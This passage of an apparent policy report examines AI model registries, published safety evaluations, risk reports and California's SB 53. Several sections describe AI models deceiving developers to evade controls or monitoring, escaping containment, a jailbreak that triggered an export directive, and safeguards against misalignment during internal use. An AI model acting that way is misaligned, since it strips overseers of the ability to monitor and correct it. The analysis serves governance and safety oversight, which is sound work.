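The Chinese lists are also incomplete. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, they generally record families of models rather than individual versions, and they leave out companies' internal deployments and non-public research. DeepSeek's first entry appeared in June 2024, seven months before the release of its R1 model shook world markets. Anyone reading the list could have learned that the company existed, but R1 came under the existing DeepSeek entry.

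### The EU database of high-risk systems

The EU database covers "high-risk" AI systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Article 49 of the AI Act requires providers to register most kinds of high-risk system before selling them or putting them into service. Public authorities that use such systems must also register. Article 71 makes the European Commission responsible for the database and requires most of it to be open to the public.

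Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that contains fewer details and that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. The public therefore can't look up some of the systems that matter most to people's liberty. Systems that help run critical infrastructure go on national registers instead.

The Act as adopted in 2024 also required providers to register systems that fell within one of the listed areas but that they had decided were not high-risk. European regulators would therefore have a list of these decisions to check, whereas New York City has no such list for its hiring law.

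No one can yet judge from the database whether registration works, because the duties for these systems don't apply until December 2, 2027. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them.

Developers report frontier models in separate notices to the Commission, which they must send within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations or of learning that it will. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of these models.

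### Public-sector registers in the UK and the Netherlands

Governments that list their own algorithms have the longest experience with public, searchable registers. The UK introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 as a voluntary scheme and made it compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. Each entry describes what a tool does, how it works and what effects it may have. Pi and colleagues found fewer than ten tools on the register in 2022 and roughly eighty by 2025.

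Making registration compulsory evidently helped, but the number of entries doesn't show how complete the register is. Nobody checks the entries, and a department that leaves out a tool can keep using it without penalty. In 2022, a House of Lords committee said keeping the register reliable would take regular reviews and some kind of penalty for missing or incomplete entries.

Entries also go out of date. In 2022, two English police forces registered DARAT, a tool for predicting domestic abuse that they had not yet put into use. The entry listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 the police had put the project on hold, but the entry had not changed and the assessment had not appeared. Pi and colleagues learned of the hold from a report by Amnesty International.

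At least one organisation, Amnesty, has used the register's entries, in its investigation of police algorithms. It was able to combine them with evidence from elsewhere, which most members of the public don't have time to do.

Better evidence on completeness comes from the Netherlands, where the national register is voluntary. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organizations which AI systems they used. They reported 433, of which only about 5% were on the public register. The Court could calculate this share because it asked the organizations directly, much as the American government could use its own air monitors to check factories' emissions reports. Private AI developers have stronger reasons than ministries to leave information out, but they may also face penalties that Dutch ministries did not.

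### Developer filings in New York and Illinois

The disclosure statements due in New York and Illinois from January 1, 2027 cover companies, not individual models. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires a company to renew its statement every two years, and Illinois's *Public Act 0538* requires renewal every year. Both laws also require early renewal if ownership of the model changes or if any reported fact, such as the company's owners or offices, changes materially.

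None of these facts change when a company starts training a new model, so a company that filed in January 2027 could train three more frontier models that year without reporting them to either state in its disclosure statement. It would still have to send the states the other reports, including the confidential summaries of risk from internal use.

The penalty for failing to file, or to correct false information, is $1,000 a day. Over a year that comes to $365,000, or about 0.07% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the rule covers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to "transmit a compliant document", a penalty that might also apply to a missing statement. Neither law expressly allows officials to reject a complete statement because they think a model is unsafe, so neither filing is a licence in the Chinese sense.

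There is a reasonable case for registering companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A company is easier to identify than a model, which its developer may retrain, merge with another or rename. The company also decides how to test and guard its models. However, a regulator that registers only companies may not know how many models each one has.

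New York could narrow this gap without a new statute. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, lets the responsible office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could ask each developer for a confidential list of the models it is training or using. The Illinois agency could add the same request to its form.

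Congress may supersede both states' laws. According to National Law Review, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would set a uniform national standard that includes audits, incident reports and model cards.

### Which registries would list an unreleased model

The registries differ most in what triggers an entry.

| Registry or duty | When an entry is due | Contents | Who can read it | If there is no entry |
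|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues' proposal | Before deployment or use | Size, training methods and data, known capabilities | Government | Deploying or using the model is illegal |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | When training is planned or under way | Training activities, security, test results | Federal government | Never tested in public |
| China, generative AI filing | Before public release | Self-assessment, data rules, test questions | Regulator; public sees a short summary | The service can't legally launch |
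| EU database of high-risk systems | Before sale or first use | Provider, system and purpose | Public, except for the non-public section | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue |
| EU notice for frontier models | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Commission; public list of models | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue |
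| New York and Illinois | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Company names, offices, owners, contacts | State; public list of companies | $1,000 a day |
| UK register | When central government uses a tool that affects the public | Purpose, workings, effects | Public | No penalty |

Suppose a Californian company with $10 billion in revenue starts training a model in March 2027 and uses 3 × 10^26 operations. From June, its engineers in San Francisco and New York use the model to write code and run experiments, but the company never releases it. This is realistic, since an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

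Under Executive Order 14110, the government would have learned of the model first, probably before March, because the order covered planned training. Hadfield and colleagues' proposal would probably have required the company to register the model by June, since it bans using an unregistered model as well as selling one. McKernon and colleagues' later version would not have required registration, because the company never deployed the model publicly.

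New York's public list would include the company but not the model. The same would be true in Illinois if the company developed or operated any frontier model there. If its earlier models were already on sale in both states, the new model would not change either list.

The Chinese system would not list the model, because the company does not offer it to anyone in China, and the UK register would not list it, because no government department uses it. The EU's notice would cover it only if the company meant to put it on the European market, or perhaps if the company used it to provide a service there. The EU's high-risk database would include it only if the company also used it for something like screening job applicants in Europe.

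So only the revoked order and the 2023 proposal would clearly have recorded this model. Early registration also has a drawback, because a developer that has just started training does not know what the model will be able to do. An entry made in March could include the planned computing power and security measures, but no test results. To be useful for severe risks, a registry would need an entry when training starts and updates when the developer's staff begin to use the model and when the developer releases it.

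### Whether registration has changed regulators' decisions

The clearest evidence that it can comes from China. If the lawyers' accounts are right, officials there have delayed launches and made companies retrain their models during the filing process. Regulators also use filing status to decide what to remove. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI governance in 2025, describes a national campaign whose first stage targeted unfiled models, among other problems. The review found that penalties nationwide mostly concerned content and filing.

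In Shanghai, officials directed 15 large platforms to remove unfiled AI products and unauthorized tools for cloning faces and voices. By June 2025, platforms in the city had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents. A similar national campaign in 2026 had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products by July, according to 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's monthly bulletin. Neither figure separates unfiled products from those that broke other rules, so the registry's contribution is unknown.

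These cases show that a registry with the power to keep products off the market can change what companies release, but in none of them is a registry known to have helped a regulator find a severe danger it would otherwise have missed. Pi and colleagues did not try to measure the effects of either register they studied, and the New York, Illinois and EU high-risk registries have not started yet.

On June 12, 2026, without relying on any registry, the US government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for compulsory testing of frontier models, reports that another company had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) and had alerted administration officials. The directive did not follow from a systematic evaluation. A registry like New York's would have given those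 officials a contact at Anthropic, which they could easily have found anyway, but no information about the jailbreak.

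## Published safety evaluations and what they have changed

A registry can show officials which companies train frontier models. To learn what those models can do, outsiders rely mainly on the safety evaluations that developers publish in system cards. Developers run most of these tests themselves and make several choices that affect the results.

### How a test becomes a published claim

The developer chooses a threat, builds a test for it, decides how hard to try to draw out the dangerous ability, sets a threshold for concern, and writes a summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, is a detailed recent example. The two are the same model, but Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users.

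Anthropic sorts chemical and biological threats into two levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of that kind. Readers can judge these definitions, but they can't see which other threats the company considered and set aside. For example, the blogger Zvi (2026) finds it odd in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company still leaves cyberattacks out of its core catastrophic threats, although the system card has a chapter on them.

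For CB-1, Anthropic used three kinds of automated test: planning how to obtain a virus, answering virology questions that included images, and designing DNA fragments that would get past gene synthesis companies' screening. For CB-2, it worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on two more tests. In one, the model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts the scores of other sequences, and designs new ones that should score highly. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people. It has not published the sequences, so the model can't have learned the answers in training, but outsiders can't repeat the test either.

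Evaluators also choose how much effort to put into getting a good performance out of the model. On the RNA task, Anthropic gave the model eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). In a second version, the model had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded attempts by an older model to learn from, and it improved on every measure. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the larger budget from that of the examples, but it shows how much a score can depend on the set-up.

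An evaluation that gives a model eight attempts at a dangerous task can miss an ability that a group trying to build a weapon would find by trying more times. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34% in eight attempts and more than 99% in a hundred. A system card may state how many attempts the evaluators made, but readers can't work out what more attempts would have revealed.

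Readers may also be unsure which version of the model was tested. Safety training makes a model refuse dangerous requests, so Anthropic used an earlier version without it for some tests. In one part of the card, Anthropic writes that it ran all these evaluations on the final version, but in another it writes that several scores came from the earlier one. Any test also provides weaker evidence if the model recognises it or adapts its behaviour to it.

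Anthropic also set a mark for each automated test, above which it would call the result notable.

| Test | Mark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to obtain a virus (two tasks) | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| DNA fragments that evade screening | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| RNA prediction and design | Above 75% of human participants | Exceeded |
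| Predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Better than a simple use of an existing protein model | Exceeded |

The model passed the threshold on every test except DNA screening, including both tests meant for CB-2. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, because the company regards the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient. It based this conclusion mainly on reports from people who tried to use the model for weapons planning. They found that the model rarely offered new ideas, accepted weak plans, misreported some earlier research, and presented guesses as firm estimates.

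Readers can't check these reports without the transcripts, and the panels were small. Of three chemistry experts, two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it 0 out of 4. Participants generally used the earlier version that had no safety training. Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were more pronounced in that version, which would make the final model look less capable than it is.

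One exercise suggests the opposite. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included experts on plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell those teams' plans from the others, and the best team without such an expert beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the non-specialists largely overcame their lack of expertise. The exercise involved only five teams and a defensive task, so it proves little about weapons, but it tested almost exactly what CB-2 covers, whether a model can replace a scarce expert.

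According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic has also narrowed its threshold for new weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them and now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give significant help to people trying to make such weapons. Publishing the thresholds let outsiders notice the change but did not prevent it. Zvi argues that developers should honour a threshold even when they think crossing it was harmless, since the point of a commitment is to bind them in advance. He also expects them to take precautions against an obviously dangerous model that technically stays below the threshold.

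Summaries leave out some of the doubt expressed in the full text. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. In the body, it writes that this is difficult to say with full confidence and that it is treating the model as CB-1 to be cautious. The summary is more alarming than the body in this case, so summaries do not always make the developer look better.

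For some threats, safety reports now have few test results to summarize. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied instead on its staff's experience with the model and on internal measures of how much AI is speeding up its research, many of which it has redacted. The testing group METR also examined the model, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion.

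### What the Transparency Index shows

Few developers publish this much about dangerous abilities. The best survey is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the California report cited its 2024 scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use.

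Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed in 89% of cases. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. A low score can therefore mean that a company withholds information or that it didn't reply.

The average went up sharply in 2024 and then most of the way back down.

| Edition | Average score | Companies | Source of the information |
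|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | Public documents that the researchers found |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | Companies' own reports, which could include new information |
| December 2025 | 40 | 13 | Seven companies' own reports; the researchers compiled six |

Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented the results as evidence that the industry is withholding key information. The scores only partly support that conclusion, because most of the indicators changed in the 2025 edition. The researchers kept only nine the same, added 55 new ones, and made the remaining 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. They also raised the standard for earning a point. In earlier years, a company could earn one for disclosing that its language model was capable of "text generation".

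The average also fell because Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the Index for the first time, with scores between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, and the fall from 58 would have been roughly half as large.

Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Mistral was among the companies that stopped submitting reports, which may account for part of the fall in its score.

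For severe risks, a few indicators are more informative than the total score. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published enough code and prompts for others to repeat its risk tests. Three companies published evidence on how well their safeguards worked, and none disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because good capability scores help sell a model, while published risks could help someone who later sues.

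The Index's total score is a poor guide to safety because every indicator counts equally. Disclosing how much water a company used in training adds as much to its score as disclosing a risk evaluation. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, for a family of models that includes one it built for about $10 million, while Anthropic scored 46. A regulator worried about catastrophic misuse would still learn more from Anthropic's system cards, because Anthropic's models are much more capable.

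Google was not among the four companies that reported risk tests at release. Its model in the Index was Gemini 2.5, and the Pro version had come out weeks before its model card. Google told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental. OpenAI said it had not published a system card for GPT-4.1 because it was not a frontier model. Neither company denied that it should report on important releases, but each decided that this release did not count, which it was free to do because reporting was voluntary.

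The 2025 scores cover the period just before SB 53 took effect, and before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. Wan and colleagues did not think the European law had affected the scores yet, but they saw an influence on the content of company disclosures. For example, Google had added harmful manipulation, a risk also named in the EU Code of Practice, to its safety framework.

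### When public testing changed products

The best evidence that publishing test results can change what AI companies do comes from tests of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. *Gender Shades*, published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, tested three commercial products on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products made very few mistakes with lighter-skinned men and a great many with darker-skinned women.

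Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year, after all three companies had released new versions. They also tested two products that the first audit had not covered, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
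| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The companies named in the first audit improved a great deal, and afterwards all of them did better than Amazon and Kairos, which it hadn't named. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the publicity mattered. Amazon and Kairos had no earlier score, so they may have been improving as well. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors used and could have tuned their products to them.

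Conditions were unusually favourable. Buolamwini and Gebru could test the products as ordinary customers, without the companies' help. Every photograph had a correct answer, which left little room to dispute the scores. The main remedy, training on more varied faces, was cheap and made the product better for customers.

Frontier safety evaluations lack most of these advantages. Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to find out what it could do for an attacker who gets past them, and usually only the developer can supply one. Whether a model can replace a scarce weapons expert is a matter of judgement. Fixing a problem that an evaluation finds can also make the product worse. For example, Anthropic expects the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some harmless requests.

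Evaluations seem to affect what Anthropic releases. It gave Mythos 5.1 the same extra restrictions on biology as its predecessor, even though it concluded that neither model reached CB-2. But Anthropic knew the results before publishing them and might have done the same had it kept them private. Showing that publication itself makes a difference requires a case in which outsiders read the results and a developer responded to them.

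The Transparency Index provides a modest example. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration they would take security measures, but by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they protected their models' weights. In the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies described such protections, some for the first time because the researchers had asked. The two groups of companies are not the same, and companies can describe their security without improving it. Those that disclosed protections for the first time were also responding to a researcher's question rather than to a test result.

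### Whether reports should come with each release

Most published evaluations appear when a model is released, and SB 53 requires its transparency reports at the same time. Some AI safety researchers consider this the wrong time. Companies are usually rushing to launch, so safety staff who are already busy must finish whatever the law requires before launch by a fixed date, and they may do it badly.

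The most dangerous period may also begin before release. By the time a model is released, the company's staff have often used it for weeks or months, and a thief could already have stolen its weights. A rule tied to release may encourage lawmakers to think of a model as harmless until customers can use it. If reporting is burdensome enough, it also gives the company another reason to keep its best model for internal use.

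Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best released one, and that it did not plan to release it. According to The Next Web, Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release. In a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Zvi. The public learned about Model 2 from a periodic risk report. A system that relied only on release-time system cards would not have required Anthropic to mention it.

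Requiring a report before internal use begins would cover models like this one, but it would move the rush to an earlier stage, when the company knows less about the model. Companies would also resist describing unannounced products. Many critics of release-time reports therefore prefer a regular schedule, such as one report every quarter. With quarterly reports, a new model can be in use for up to three months before a report covers it, and until then results from the previous model serve as evidence about it. This is reasonable if each model is only slightly more capable than the last and the safeguards have some margin. It is less reasonable if AI speeds up AI research and models improve much more in three months.

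There are good reasons to keep a report at release as well. Launches are public, so anyone can notice when a system card is missing, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Release is also when millions of people gain access to the model, including those who intend to misuse it. And a company eager to launch has a strong incentive to finish the report if the launch depends on it.

Reports published on a regular schedule are still written under time pressure. Anthropic asked a copy of Mythos 5, with access to internal messages and documents, to review part of the August risk report. The model criticized one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address some of them in more detail, but it published the report anyway. The report appeared on August 14 and covered events only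 up to July 15.

### Risk reports or safety cases

The content of a safety report matters as much as its date. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, argues that AI companies should instead publish all significant information about the danger, whether reassuring or worrying. These *risk reports* would cover incidents, broken commitments, employees' views, and risks that the company lacks the evidence to rule out. They would not have to conclude how large the risk is.

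Redwood's main concern is that researchers writing a safety case, whose task is to argue that a model is safe, will tend to look for reasons to believe it. The company would probably go ahead even without a good argument, so the researchers would also feel pressure to make a weak one look strong. Redwood adds that experts disagree deeply about the risks, which makes evidence more useful to them than a company's verdict. It also does not think that checking whether companies follow their own safety policies is enough, because it considers the policies too weak and vague.

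The main counterargument is that risk reports could reward developers for not looking for dangers. When the burden of proof is on a developer to show that its model is safe, missing evidence is a reason to stop. If the developer only has to report the evidence, missing evidence can look like an absence of danger, and developers control much of what anyone can find out. Economists expect disclosure duties to encourage similar strategic ignorance.

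Redwood agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but doubts that demanding safety cases would achieve this. It expects developers to produce bad safety cases, and does not think a government would act just because a safety case was poorly argued. It also thinks employees are less likely to search for evidence of danger if their job is to argue for safety. As a compromise, it proposes including a safety case in the risk report, where outsiders can criticize it alongside the other evidence.

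This reply is persuasive about how people behave inside companies, but it answers only part of the objection. A risk report doesn't set a point at which the developer must stop, so someone else has to read it, decide the risk is too high and have the power to act. A safety case at least gives a regulator a simple question to answer, although no American state has given a regulator the power to block a release on that basis.

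Redwood also proposes that independent experts read the unredacted report, judge whether the redactions hide important evidence, and publish their comments. Anthropic has tried much of this. For a 2025 pilot report, it showed METR all the redacted text and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). In February 2026, Anthropic published its first full risk report, with others to follow every three to six months.

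Expert readers can find weaknesses in a published evaluation, as METR (2026) did when it reviewed one part of the February report. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model automating research, but METR found that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, which METR considered too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

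METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. With only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. It had expected the same after reviewing a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In both cases, outside criticism seems to have improved the document, but there is no sign that it changed how Anthropic used the model.

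The August 2026 report is stronger evidence for Redwood's position, because its most serious disclosure was a failure of safeguards, not a test result. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of suspicious requests. Many of the vendors that hired these people had no screening that could stop someone who wanted to build a weapon.

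When Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model, it found no clearly concerning misuse, and it considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. But the discovery led it to raise its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and to think it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. People who read its system cards during those 11 months could not have known about the gap. A safety case written at the time would probably have left it out too, since Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report.

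Zvi was sceptical of risk reports at first but now thinks he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. His approval depends on the assumption that the company is not leaving out the worst ones. An AI model's review of the August report criticised Anthropic for entirely redacting one incident. According to the review, the incident was among the most informative about whether Anthropic's AI systems behave as intended, and the company could have described it in general terms. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can order an outside review of these reports but did not order one for August.

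## California's SB 53 in its first year

Anthropic chooses to publish its risk reports and decides what to redact. Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required some disclosures of this kind. Large frontier developers must follow safety frameworks that they write themselves, so the law's strictness depends on what they write. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

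### Who must do what

A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations. Whether it counts as a large frontier developer depends on its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A start-up could therefore spend billions of dollars of investors' money on training and still avoid the heavier duties placed on large developers, because it had little revenue the year before.

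Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in AGORA's copy of the law, the penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would face no fine under SB 53 itself. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government.

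A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside testers, the security of unreleased weights, and the danger that a model in internal use will get around the company's oversight. The law doesn't specify the thresholds or how strong the safeguards should be. A developer could probably satisfy the requirement on outside testers by explaining that it seldom uses them.

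When a large developer releases a model, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outsiders were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. The same applies to a "substantially modified" version of an older model, but the developer decides whether a modification is substantial and explains in its framework how it does so.

An update to Google's Gemini 3 in February 2026 shows why that decision matters. Gallagher describes the case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The new version of the model's "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the group that the evaluations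 of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that Google had carried out others. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated mode was already running on this new model, which would mean that the public used it for seven days before Google published its evaluations.

A large developer can set its own reasonable schedule for sending the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risk from internal use of its models. The office may give access only to staff who need the information, and nobody can obtain the summaries through a public records request.

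A developer must report an incident to the same office within 15 days. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The public can also submit reports, though the office doesn't have to read them. The office can share what it learns with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 doesn't let the office inspect a company, demand more information or delay a release.

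Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. A large developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. Such a statement isn't penalized if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The law doesn't specify whether a breach that lasts a month counts as one violation or as a new violation each day. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

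### What counts as a critical safety incident

Each of the four clauses in the definition has a condition that excludes some serious events.

| Clause | What it requires | An event that would fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft | Death or bodily injury as a result | A foreign government copies the weights, and nobody is hurt |
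| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | On the most natural reading, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, by one of the listed routes | An unsupervised model carries out a cyberattack that does $300 million in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury as a result | A model escapes and destroys data |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | A material increase in catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke the deception | A model gets around the controls without deceiving anyone |

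The first three clauses apply only after someone has suffered harm. Only the fourth can produce an early warning, and it depends on the developer's own judgement about catastrophic risk. A developer has to give reasons when it reports an event, but not when it decides that an event doesn't qualify.

The exception for tests covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. A model that deceived its developer during a test of something else, such as hacking skill, could still meet the fourth clause.

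The listed routes to a catastrophe also leave gaps. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang used a model to shut down a power grid and supervised it throughout, the attack would not fit that route, however much damage it did. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and from the federal government's lawful activities.

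The legislature used wider wording in SB 53's whistleblower protections, where the first clause also covers access to weights that results in damage to or loss of property. The law elsewhere defines property to include intangible property, so under that wording the theft of the weights might itself qualify.

### What developers may redact

Trade secrecy is probably the broadest ground on which a developer can redact a published document. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, explains that almost any information can qualify if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy has commercial value. This can include research ideas, knowledge of what doesn't work, and even the fact that the company has achieved a particular capability, which a regulator worried about severe risks may need to know.

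Hattingh gives the example of a developer that invents a very efficient safety test, which a competitor could copy from the basic idea alone. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and readers could not judge whether the test was any good. Companies can also redact information that is not a trade secret. Courts decide what qualifies only when a dispute reaches them, so a company with an arguable claim has a strong incentive to redact first.

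In a review of draft bills in four states, including California, Hattingh proposed that states forbid trade secret redactions of anything the public needs in order to understand a catastrophic risk, and that they set up a procedure for challenging redactions. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government contest trade secret claims and let members of the public petition it to do so. California adopted neither proposal when it enacted SB 53 two weeks later.

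The enacted law does limit redactions. It allows only those "necessary" to protect a secret, so the attorney general could argue against excessive ones. Because developers must keep the full text for five years, investigators could later compare it with the public version. Developers may also redact only the documents they publish, not their incident reports or their summaries for the state. But no official has to compare the two versions of any document, and a developer can leave an awkward fact out of a summary without redacting anything.

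A constitutional problem could also make a stricter law harder to pass later. American courts treat trade secrets as property, which the government can't take without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not publish pesticide data it had promised to keep secret, but could publish data Monsanto submitted after the promise no longer applied. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a law on publishing the ingredients of tobacco products, even though nobody had expressly promised the companies secrecy. Hattingh fears that laws like SB 53 will lead AI developers to expect secrecy, and that courts will then protect that expectation.

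Developers are already making arguments of this kind. In December 2025, xAI asked a federal court to block a separate California law on disclosing training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the company's first to pass the thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached the level the company calls "High", so it decided to treat the model as if it had.

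OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety policy, sets out the requirements for that level in a table of capabilities, the harms they could lead to and the safeguards needed. For cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, in case the model itself works against the company while its staff are using it. This requirement has no exceptions, but the table describes the harm such a model could do "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The model could get past the systems that contain and monitor it, and so undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

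The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had always meant the safeguards to apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy, which it said this model had not shown. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

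The two sides mainly disagreed about whether OpenAI needed the safeguards, not whether it had them. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this could not prevent harm well enough to meet the standard for the formal safeguards report its framework requires.

The wording favours the Midas Project. The framework lists this safeguard without conditions among those a High model needs. When the framework was new, the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that cybersecurity was the only category to trigger safeguards of this type. Gallagher says that the blogger Zvi and the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler also found the text unambiguous.

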